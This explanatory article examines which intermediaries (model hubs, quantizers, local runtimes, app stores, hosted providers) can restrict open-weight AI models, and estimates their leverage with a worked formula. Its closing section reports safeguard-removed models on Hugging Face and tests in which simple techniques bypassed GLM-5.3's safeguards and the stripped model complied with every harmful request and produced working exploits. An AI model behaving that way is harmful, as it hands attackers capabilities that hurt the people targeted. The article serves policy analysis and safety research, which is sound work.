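# Who can still restrict open AI models once people run them on their own devices

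## How an open model reaches a personal device

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and a program combines them with a user's text to produce the model's answer. Most people use a model through its developer's servers. ChatGPT users, for example, send text to OpenAI and get text back, while the weights stay on machines that OpenAI controls. Other developers release models with open weights, which means they put the trained numbers online for anyone to download. From then on, anyone whose device has enough memory can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

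Almost everyone who runs an open model relies on intermediaries, which are organisations or projects that handle, convert, distribute or run the model, rather than downloading the raw numbers and writing a program to run them. A government, a developer or the intermediary itself may want to restrict the model at one of these points. An intermediary's leverage is how much its action changes who uses the model. A bypass is any way a user obtains or runs the model despite a restriction, and displacement is the movement of models or users to another route after a restriction.

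For example, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026 as the first open-weight model in its Qwen4 family, while the flagship Qwen4-Max stayed closed, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*.

### From upload to app

The developer begins with a model hub, a site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the main one; others include Civitai, known for image models, and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Qwen put the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. Besides the files, the model's page there has a discussion board, instructions for opening the model in various programs, and ready-made prompts for having a coding agent train the model further or shrink it on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face also promoted the model on its blog, where *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) presented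 it on release day as one for on-device use.

A hub can count downloads and link them to accounts when users are logged in. It controls whether a model has a page, how easily people can find that page through search, and whether to gate downloads by requiring users to log in, accept terms or wait for approval. It cannot see what people later ask the model on their own devices.

Other people then upload derivatives, which are versions of the model they have altered, for example by training it further, merging it with another model or quantizing it. Some derivatives are safeguard-removed models, altered so that they seldom refuse requests.

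Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, matters most for personal devices. It lets a model fit in less memory but loses some quality. A quantizer is a person or group that publishes quantized copies of other people's models. The software company Unsloth, for example, had early access to Qwen4 from the developer and offers copies at seven sizes (1 to 6 bits, and 8 bits), according to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*. Most are in GGUF, a format that stores weights and metadata in one file and works with llama.cpp and related programs. The quantizer chooses which models to convert, at what sizes and with what default settings, but it can track only the download count on its own page.

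People often download these second-hand copies instead of the developer's own. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of Hugging Face's download logs, found that among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account lmstudio-community drew 16.4% of downloads. That account repackages other developers' models for the desktop app LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account drew 9.6%. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, but the file that most users run may be in an account other than the developer's, so acting on the developer's page alone may not reach it.

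The model then needs a local runtime, software that runs it on the user's own machine. Many other runtimes build on llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how llama.cpp loads the weights, manages memory and carries out the calculations that generate each token (a word or piece of a word). Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, depend on it. *Local model inference with Ollama* (Swanson, 2026) gives the user only three steps: install the program, enter one command to download a model, and enter another to start it.

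Every prompt and answer passes through the runtime, but the runtime is on the user's machine, and llama.cpp's makers advertise that it sends them no usage reports. The maintainers therefore know very little about any individual user. They do control which models the runtime can load, because a new model design needs new code. Local Model Watch's *koboldcpp v1.126公開* (2026) reported the day after the release that koboldcpp, another runtime, had gained support for Qwen4 by adding new llama.cpp code. Maintainers also choose the default catalogue and the site from which the program downloads.

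The last step is an app with a chat window, running on an operating system. Unsloth also makes one for macOS, Windows and Linux, which users can download directly from the company's website. On phones, most people install apps through the official store, and installing from anywhere else is called sideloading. A store operator can refuse or remove an app and has a record of which accounts installed it. An operating-system vendor sets the rules on which programs may run. Neither normally learns which model file a user loads in the app.

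These roles overlap. Unsloth both quantizes models and makes an app, and Hugging Face, the hub, now employs llama.cpp's founding team.

### The hosted route

A user without the memory or patience to run a model locally can turn to a hosted open-model provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. The user's device sends requests and receives answers over the internet, but the weights never reach it. Hosted versions appear very quickly. On the morning of 5 December, *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) already listed nine providers for the new model, most charging a few cents per million input tokens.

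Here the intermediary has far more control, because the prompts and answers are on its machines and it can usually link them to an account and a payment method. It can filter or refuse a request, close the account, or stop offering the model. But a customer whom one provider turns away can try eight others.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from a hosted service to downloadable weights within two weeks. Willison (2026) tried the model through Moonshot's service on 23 October and reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised the weights for 4 November. Moonshot could still have changed its mind about who got the model until it released the weights, but not afterwards.

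A single program can offer both routes. Ollama runs models locally but offers cloud access to those too big for the user's hardware, according to OpenAlternative's *Ollama*. Knowing which app someone uses is therefore not enough to tell whether a provider is running the model.

### Why a downloaded copy keeps working

Once a GGUF file is on a user's disk, the model runs without a server and works the same way offline. The file contains the weights and the metadata that the runtime needs, and the runtime is an ordinary program that generates text on the user's own processor. It does not check for a licence, and neither the developer nor the hub can send a signal to switch the model off.

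In 2026, after OpenAI's testing of a frontier model caused an intrusion at Hugging Face, the company asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack data, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. No outside provider could refuse the request, and none could refuse a user with worse intentions who ran the model the same way.

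A restriction imposed after publication mostly affects new downloads, updates and ease of use. People who do not yet have the file must look elsewhere, though anyone who has it can upload an identical copy. Someone who loses access to new runtime versions can still run today's models but may be unable to load next year's, because new models can require new code, as Qwen4 did in koboldcpp. A model that has dropped out of search results and one-click menus is still available to anyone determined to find it, but casual users may never come across it.

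An automatic app update, or an operating system that blocks a program, can still disrupt a local setup after the model has been downloaded. But the weights stay on the disk, and another program can open them.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether someone can take the local route at all comes down largely to memory, and the estimate is simple:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

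Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at that precision and about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. The table applies this calculation to a range of open models. The parameter counts for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). The count for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, comes from Just Security.

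| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Any 8B model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.5 TB | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 3.4 TB | 850 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the rule predicts. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in its main part, another 2 billion that speed up generation, and a lookup table of about 20 billion, which is why Hugging Face's page gives 57 billion for a "35B" model. The lookup table can stay on the disk. For the other 37 billion parameters, the rule gives 18.5 GB at 4 bits. Unsloth lists its 4-bit files at 20.5 to 24.7 GB, or 4.4 to 5.3 bits per weight, because quantizers usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. By the same calculation,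 the smallest "1-bit" file, at 9.8 GB, averages about two bits per weight. Compressing a model that far makes its output worse. *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), on the blog TerminalBytes, uses the heading "brain damage, measured" for its test of a 1-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B.

The model needs memory beyond what its weights take up, mainly to store intermediate results, which accumulate as the conversation gets longer. If the weights barely fit in the device's memory, there is only room for short conversations.

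Lee and colleagues point out that a runtime has to move the weights from memory to the processor for every token, and that this often takes longer than the calculation. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8 27B requires moving 13.5 GB per token, so a machine that moves 100 GB a second can generate at most about 7 tokens a second. The "A3B" in Qwen4's name means that only 3 billion parameters are active for any one token. This reduces the data moved to 1.5 GB per token and raises the limit on the same machine to about 67 tokens a second. All 35 billion parameters must still be accessible, so the design makes the model faster but saves little space.

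### What runs on a phone, a laptop and a desktop

Phones run the smallest models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) covers four open models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest needs about 4.5 GB of memory, so a recent phone should be able to hold any of the four, though a model that fits may still not be comfortable to use.

Laptops can run a much wider choice of models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b needs about 16 GB of memory, which Swanson thinks most laptops can manage. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, Unsloth suggests a 3-bit copy on an 18 GB device or a 4-bit copy on a 24 GB one. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) describes using Google's Gemma 4 26B on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB to reorganise code and write tests. Boykis put it at about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models, based on personal impression rather than a formal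 test. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, was also impressed with that model on a MacBook, though the laptop got very hot.

A high-end desktop runs the same class of model faster and with less compression. TerminalBytes ran Qwen3.8 27B on a Mac Studio for ten days to summarise news feeds and file scanned documents. A few very expensive desktops have several hundred gigabytes of memory and could hold a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB before working memory, so it needs a rack of specialised machines, either owned or rented.

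Small open models appear to be much weaker than the largest ones, but their scores on the Intelligence Index are hard to compare over time because the testing company Artificial Analysis revises it. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026, one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its score fell to 20 on version 5 of the index because the tests had changed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). In December Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25, the best result for any model under 150 billion parameters, against 28 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports a score of 11 for that 15-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. If that was on the same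 version, the best open model scores more than twice as high as the best one for a laptop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) converts such gaps into time by looking up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure, on 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by skill. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January at four months, but its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October.

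The best estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports a gap within that range, with Qwen3.5 27B matching GPT-5 at its medium setting in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. The models a laptop owner can run in late 2026 are probably most of a year behind the frontier, perhaps more. Small models run on ordinary devices and need no intermediary once the file has arrived. The open models that trail by only three or four months are mostly too big for such devices, so their users still depend on specialised machines that somebody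 has to own or rent out.

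## Estimating how much leverage an intermediary has

Hugging Face can take down a model's page in minutes, but the number of people who then go without the model could be large or close to zero. Anyone deciding where to place a restriction should first ask five questions about the intermediary:

1. How many of the people who want the model would get it there?
2. Can the intermediary recognise the model, including altered copies?
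3. Does it have the power to act, and a reason to?
4. How cheaply can users go elsewhere?
5. Whom else would the restriction hit?

### Where the idea of a gatekeeper comes from

The questions come from legal work on fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main culprits in misconduct but could have prevented it. For example, a company that wants to mislead investors may need an accountant to approve its books, and an accountant who refuses can stop the fraud. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

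*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies the idea to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with practicable penalties. Second, gatekeepers must not have enough reason of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

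People who misuse a model offline are rarely penalized, which is a good reason to look to intermediaries. But Kraakman was writing about misconduct, and running an open model is normally legal, so Kraakman's argument fits a model built for crime much better than a general-purpose model that a few users abuse.

### Reach

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use the hubs of global networks against each other. A state can cut others off from a hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, or collect the information passing through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. The main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Networks like this tend to concentrate because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected.

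Model distribution is concentrated too. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint and model hubs as a possible "regulatory access point", where a regulator can reach many developers and users through one company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

A hub's total traffic is a poor guide to its reach for any one model, so a regulator needs to know how that model's users get it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies of safeguard-removed models. It also found that 43% of apps using such models named Ollama in their documentation, while 14% referred to direct Hugging Face downloads.

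An intermediary's reach also affects how much can fairly be asked of it. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* argues against giving a family blogger the same duties as the BBC's discussion forums. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist who posts a few quantized files should have lighter duties than Hugging Face, though the busiest quantizers may reach more users than many companies do.

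### Recognition

Kraakman distinguished several roles a gatekeeper can play, two of which Zittrain summarizes. A bouncer turns people away on simple criteria. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with a client and can monitor what the client does.

A hub can screen files reasonably well. It can automatically match exact copies of a listed file with little effort, but a quantized or further-trained copy is a different file, so the hub has to rely on descriptions, complaints or testing to identify it. A hosted provider can supervise how a model is used because it handles every prompt. The maintainers of a local runtime can neither screen nor supervise a model already on someone's disk.

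A hub can also recognise a model more easily than it can judge one. Gorwa and Veale point out that a hub can most easily consider what a model's developer intended. To find out what people could do with the model, or are already doing, the hub needs technical testing or monitoring outside its own site. Gorwa and Veale see little evidence that anyone can easily automate this analysis.

### Power and incentive

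In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state can use a hub as leverage only if the hub is hard to avoid, the state has physical or legal authority over it, and the state's own laws and agencies allow it to use that authority. Where several states share control of the hubs, they have to cooperate.

Hugging Face has a presence in the United States and France, while ModelScope is Chinese, so an American order could remove a model from Hugging Face but leave it on ModelScope. A government might also be able to get download records for a model that it has no power to remove. Farrell and Newman found a similar imbalance in the United States, which could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off.

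An intermediary's leverage also depends on whether it wants to act. According to Gorwa and Veale, hubs hesitate to remove any model with a potentially beneficial use and prefer to make access less convenient. Some also lack the staff to do more. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees when Gorwa and Veale wrote. They argue that a hub can work as an access point only if it has the resources to act carefully, fairly and proportionately, and they doubt that hubs can do this without outside help.

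Hosted platforms have stronger reasons to act. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes platforms that add their own filter to another company's model because the supplier's filter does not meet all of their obligations. A request then has to pass both filters.

### How easily users can go elsewhere

Open models do worst on Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers be reliable whatever alternatives wrongdoers have, and Zittrain's history of music sharing helps explain why. Napster ran a central directory of the files on its users' computers, so courts could expect it to act when copyright owners reported a song. In March 2000, while Napster was in legal trouble, two programmers at a company owned by AOL released Gnutella, which let computers search each other without a central directory. AOL withdrew the program the next day, but imitations were running within a week. Napster eventually shut down,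 and by most credible accounts unauthorised sharing grew.

Grokster, which made a later file-sharing program, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 and closed, but the copies on people's computers kept working. Users still needed other users to be online, whereas someone with an open model on disk can run it without anyone else.

Farrell and Newman's chokepoints work because leaving is hard. Facebook users lose touch with friends who don't leave too, and a bank that left SWIFT would have to persuade other banks to follow. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and a model file looks much like such a commodity. The same file works just as well from a small host. Hugging Face's hold on users seems to rest mainly on convenience and on everyone knowing to look there.

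Evidence from social media should therefore be applied to open models with care. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) notes that alternative platforms often attract smaller or more fragmented audiences, which gives a banned community a good reason not to move. But a downloaded model works just as well if it comes from a site with few users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that restricting access to open models can contain some risk, but displacement may cancel the gain unless other safeguards are in place.

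### Costs to everyone else

Zittrain expected regulators who could no longer act through central services to turn to software authors and operating-system vendors, who could use automatic updates to disable programs on people's own computers. He opposed this because users might start avoiding software that updates itself, and because a government that panicked briefly could impose limits that last for years.

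Restricting an open model can have very broad side effects. An operating system that blocked llama.cpp to stop one model would also stop every other model its users run with it. A hub that removes a single file affects far fewer people. *The New Gatekeepers* also warns that a badly designed scheme for having private firms enforce public rules gives those firms a lot of authority and makes them accountable to nobody.

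### A rough estimate

The following estimate is this reference's own arithmetic and does not come from any of the works above:

reduction in use = (1 − h) × c × d × (1 − s)

- h is the share of intended users who already hold a copy.
- c is the share of the rest who would use this intermediary.
- d is the share of their attempts that it blocks.
- s is the share of blocked users who succeed another way.

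Reach determines c. Recognition, power and incentive together determine d, and s depends on how easily users can go elsewhere. The formula leaves out harm to other people, so a decision-maker has to weigh that separately.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model, with h = 0.5, c = 0.8, d = 0.6 and s = 0.7. Half already hold a copy, which leaves 500. Of those, 400 would use this intermediary, and it blocks 240. Of the people blocked, 70% get the model some other way, so 72 go without, or about 7% of the original 1,000. If s is 0.3 instead, 168 go without, or about 17%.

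The table changes one or two of these invented values at a time.

| Case | h | c | d | s | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Other routes are harder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 17% |
| Nobody has a copy yet | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14% |
| Most people have a copy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Every attempt fails | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 12% |
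| Every attempt fails and there is no other route | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

Even the perfect block in the last row affects only 40% of users, because the other 60% already have the file or would never have come to this intermediary. Acting before anyone has a copy doubles the effect in the starting example. A public warning can raise h, as when Civitai users saved models they feared the site would remove.

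A copy of Kimi K3 is useless to someone without the machines to run it, so h should include only people who can run the copy they hold. If a hub removes the developer's page and a user finds a quantized copy on the same hub, that is either a failed block or a successful bypass, and counting it as both would understate the effect. The result is a number of people, which may have little to do with the amount of harm. It also covers only one model, so a blocked user who switches to a similar model still counts as a success.

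### Casual and determined users

Doubling d usually won't double the effect, because d and s are not independent. A stricter block also changes who is in the blocked group. A login page mostly puts off people who were barely interested, and few of them will look elsewhere. Full removal also stops people who badly want the model, and most of those will keep looking.

Of the 400 people in the example who would use the intermediary, suppose 240 are casual users, 20% of whom would find another route if blocked, and 160 are determined users, 90% of whom would. A login page that turns away half the casual users and none of the determined ones has d = 0.3 and s = 0.2, so it stops 96 people. Full removal has d = 1, but s rises to 0.48, so it stops 208. Full removal therefore turns away more than three times as many people as the login page but stops only about twice as many.

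If a hub removes every copy it hosts, instead of just the developer's page, it raises d but may lower s, because the easiest bypass is gone. However, a conspicuous ban may prompt people to set up other hosts, and Gorwa and Veale mention a peer-to-peer hub designed to prevent moderation.

Casual users have a low s because even a small inconvenience can outweigh their interest. Zittrain expected many music listeners to pay a small fee rather than hunt for free files that were still available. Determined users will spend hours searching and need to succeed only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can get rehosted copies of a withdrawn model.

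For this reason, it is better to estimate the effect separately for each group. With the numbers above, and the same h and c for both groups, full removal cuts use by 32% among casual users and 4% among determined ones. The second figure is probably too high, since determined users are more likely to have saved a copy already. A restriction could therefore work reasonably well at keeping a model away from curious teenagers but do almost nothing about a skilled criminal group.

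### Why good numbers are scarce

Nobody has a full count of who holds a model. One download can supply many people, and one person or automated program can download the same file many times. Hub logs also leave out copies that people pass on privately or get from another site, so nobody can calculate h from them, and calculating c also requires knowing the traffic everywhere else.

An intermediary could measure part of d from its records of refused requests. But a user who searches for a model, finds nothing and gives up may leave no such record. After a successful bypass, the evidence is usually on another company's servers or on the user's own disk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the complex supply chains of open models make it harder to identify where intervention would be effective.

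The term s is the hardest to measure because it requires following the same people from one site to another. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) tracked talk of migration among users of Reddit and Voat, a rival forum, but could not match accounts across the two sites, so it could not establish that any particular person had moved. Measuring s is even harder for downloads, since many leave no public post.

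Someone using the estimate will mostly be guessing at s, so they should give a range. If s is between 0.3 and 0.7, the reduction in the starting example is between 7% and 17%.

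## Removing or gating a model on a hub

A hub can restrict a model in several ways without deleting it. In June 2022, Hugging Face had to choose publicly among these options for a language model called GPT-4chan.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan forum known for far-right hate. He then ran a bot that used the model to post on the same forum more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in a demo. Gorwa and Veale recount how a graduate student entered harmless tweets into the demo. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

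Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. He disapproved of the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment. These changes would have stopped curious visitors from trying the model in a browser but kept it available to people with the skill to run it themselves.

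Hugging Face eventually blocked all downloads of the model. Its staff said they could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect toxic speech. The company had no content policy for such a case, so it was working out the rules as it went. The model's page and its discussion stayed online.

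### What each step costs the user

A year later, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) listed the steps the company considers when users flag a model as high risk. The company can show the model less often in trending lists and feeds, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access. The requests work only if the uploader agrees or fears a harsher step. The table lists the other steps a hub can take.

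| Step | What it costs the user | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Report and review | Nothing until the hub acts | Why someone thinks the model breaks a rule |
| Warning label | One click | What sort of material the model produces |
| Gating | An account, contact details, sometimes a wait | Who should have access, and how to check them |
| Disabling demos and one-click deployment | Suitable hardware or a rented machine, and some skill | Whether the harm comes mainly from casual use |
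| Hiding from search and feeds | Knowing the model's name or having a link | Whether promotion by the hub adds to the harm |
| Removing the repository | Finding another copy | Whether the breach justifies cutting off legitimate users too |
| Banning the uploader | Losing a regular source | Whether the uploader keeps breaking the rules |

The first step, reporting a repository, opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The uploader can reply and other people can add evidence, but everyone watching also learns that the model may soon disappear, which gives them a good reason to download it. Public reporting also depends on someone noticing the model. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined data on 1.12 million models on the hub and found that only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. A harmful model that few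 people visit could stay up for a long time before anyone complains.

Warning labels do very little to stop someone who wants the model. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag triggers a pop-up that users can click past or switch off in their settings. ConductAtlas, a site that archives and analyses platforms' policies, classes the tag as a disclosure tool, with no verified control over access. The tag does keep people from stumbling on violent or sexual material.

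Gates vary widely in strength. Some only require a user to accept a licence and share contact details. Hugging Face did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale were writing, and they suggest that this kind of gate could amount to "friction theatre". Access to Meta's Llama 2 was stricter, because Hugging Face limited it to email addresses on a list that Meta supplied. Somebody has to vet applicants for such a list, and a hobbyist uploader is unlikely to have the time or the desire to do it.

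Gorwa and Veale also doubt that disabling a demo achieves much, because users can easily run the model on another company's machines. Losing the demo probably matters more when the model is too big to run at home.

Hugging Face does not routinely publish its decisions to hide models from its lists, so it is hard to know how often it does this. Removals are easier to see because the model's page stays up with a notice that the content breaks the company's policy, as on the page titled *Access to this model has been disabled*.

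### What a reviewer has to judge

A model is harder to moderate than a photo, which moderators can judge by looking at it. A model both stores content and works as a general tool, and moderators need a different kind of evidence to judge each function.

Models can memorise parts of their training data, and GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. A reviewer can test for this by entering the beginning of a known passage and checking whether the model continues it word for word. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt produces illegal or copyrighted material, hosting the model is much the same as hosting that material. But a model can also imitate a person's voice, or assemble a profile of someone from scattered facts, without having stored a single original. The hub often cannot see the training data, so it may discover these abilities only once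 people are using the model.

The easiest evidence to get about a model as a tool is the uploader's own description, but it is often missing. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research in which uploaders declared the training datasets for only 14% of models and documented possible biases for 18%. The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the hub has models scanned for malicious code. Such a scan protects the person downloading the file, but it cannot show whether the model would help that person attack somebody else.

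Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms that set out which tests or records of misuse a complainant should supply. These would move some of the work from a small moderation team to the people requesting removal. They would also suit well-funded complainants better than private individuals, such as someone who has found a model of their face.

### How GitHub and Civitai handled similar cases

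GitHub, the software-sharing site that Microsoft owns, faced the dual-use problem, in which the same code can help both attackers and defenders, before the model hubs did. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software that hacking groups were already exploiting. This angered security researchers, who routinely publish such code once a fix is out so that others can learn from it. GitHub first drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks, but after consulting users it narrowed the rule to people who use GitHub's servers to deliver malware during an attack. This let it interrupt automated delivery while still allowing researchers to download the code by hand.

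GitHub's record on deepfakes is less reassuring. In 2018 it put a popular face-swapping project behind a login, but it seems to have dropped the requirement by the following year. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after an outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and posted it on GitHub, which quickly removed those copies. GitHub did not keep looking for copies after enforcing its rule, and Gorwa and Veale found several there in autumn 2023. The current rule, in GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, bars projects that are designed for or encourage making sexual images of people without their consent. Reviewers consider a project's context, including how its makers configure and market it.

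Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation and terms of service that its staff said they had copied. By mid-2023 it had banned sexual depictions of real people and was scanning uploaded images automatically. It also promised that a person would check new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But uploaders decide whether to apply that mark, and 404 Media found uploaders using coded labels to hide what their models were for. In April 2024 Civitai launched Vault, private storage that keeps a model available to a user after its removal from the public site. By offering this, Civitai has largely given up the ability to take a model away from its existing users.

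### Hugging Face's rules and its record

Hugging Face wrote proper rules in response to GPT-4chan. The current policy is dated April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of their content generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. Content that clearly violates the policy or the law counts as "restricted content", which calls for immediate action. The company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, so on paper it has nearly full power over its own site.

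ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists non-consensual sexual content among the things the policy prohibits, and models for making it have turned up on the hub repeatedly:

- In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced them to users who had saved models before a Civitai ban and uploaded them again.
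- In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with explicit filenames.
- In June 2026, the same outlet reported tools for making fake nudes of a former Trump cabinet official and other senior American politicians.
- In July 2026, Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*, covered an investigation by researchers. Its summary line attributes the problem to "the majority" of the hub's models, which can hardly mean all of them, since a great many produce only text.

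The explicit filenames are the most damaging detail, because a simple keyword search of titles would have found those models without testing or difficult judgements about dual use. The failure to find them seems to reflect a shortage of staff or attention more than a technical limit.

Hubs may also apply their rules unevenly to models that imitate political leaders. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that generated audio of China's President Xi Jinping singing. Its reasons included the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political use, and its own rule against impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* (2023) found models on the hub that did essentially the same for Joe Biden, then the American president. Gorwa and Veale add that Hugging Face first redacted the request behind one removal, then attributed it to the rightsholder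 after press coverage. It remained unclear whether anyone in government had pushed for the removal. When Chinese authorities asked GitHub in 2021 to remove similar Xi models, many stayed accessible from Europe.

A hub that enforces any condition uploaders write into their licences can justify removing almost anything. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs should at least limit enforcement to licences on an approved list.

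### Safeguard-removed models and GLM-5.3

According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That count leaves out models without such tags and probably includes many versions of the same few models.

Hugging Face's policy does not clearly cover models with their safeguards removed. It prohibits content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that rarely refuses requests may not have been designed for any of these. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model that was advertised in its title for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed,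 behind a form that required users to accept conditions. Other uploaders' models also stayed up, including one described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

GLM-5.3 matters because it is unusually good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone alter and redistribute the model, so a hub cannot remove a derivative for being made without permission. At 4 bits per weight, the model's 320 billion parameters take up about 160 GB, which is too much for an ordinary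 laptop, but a criminal group could run it on a rented server.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model could build complete working attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The team concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that it can also help defenders. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in one test the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

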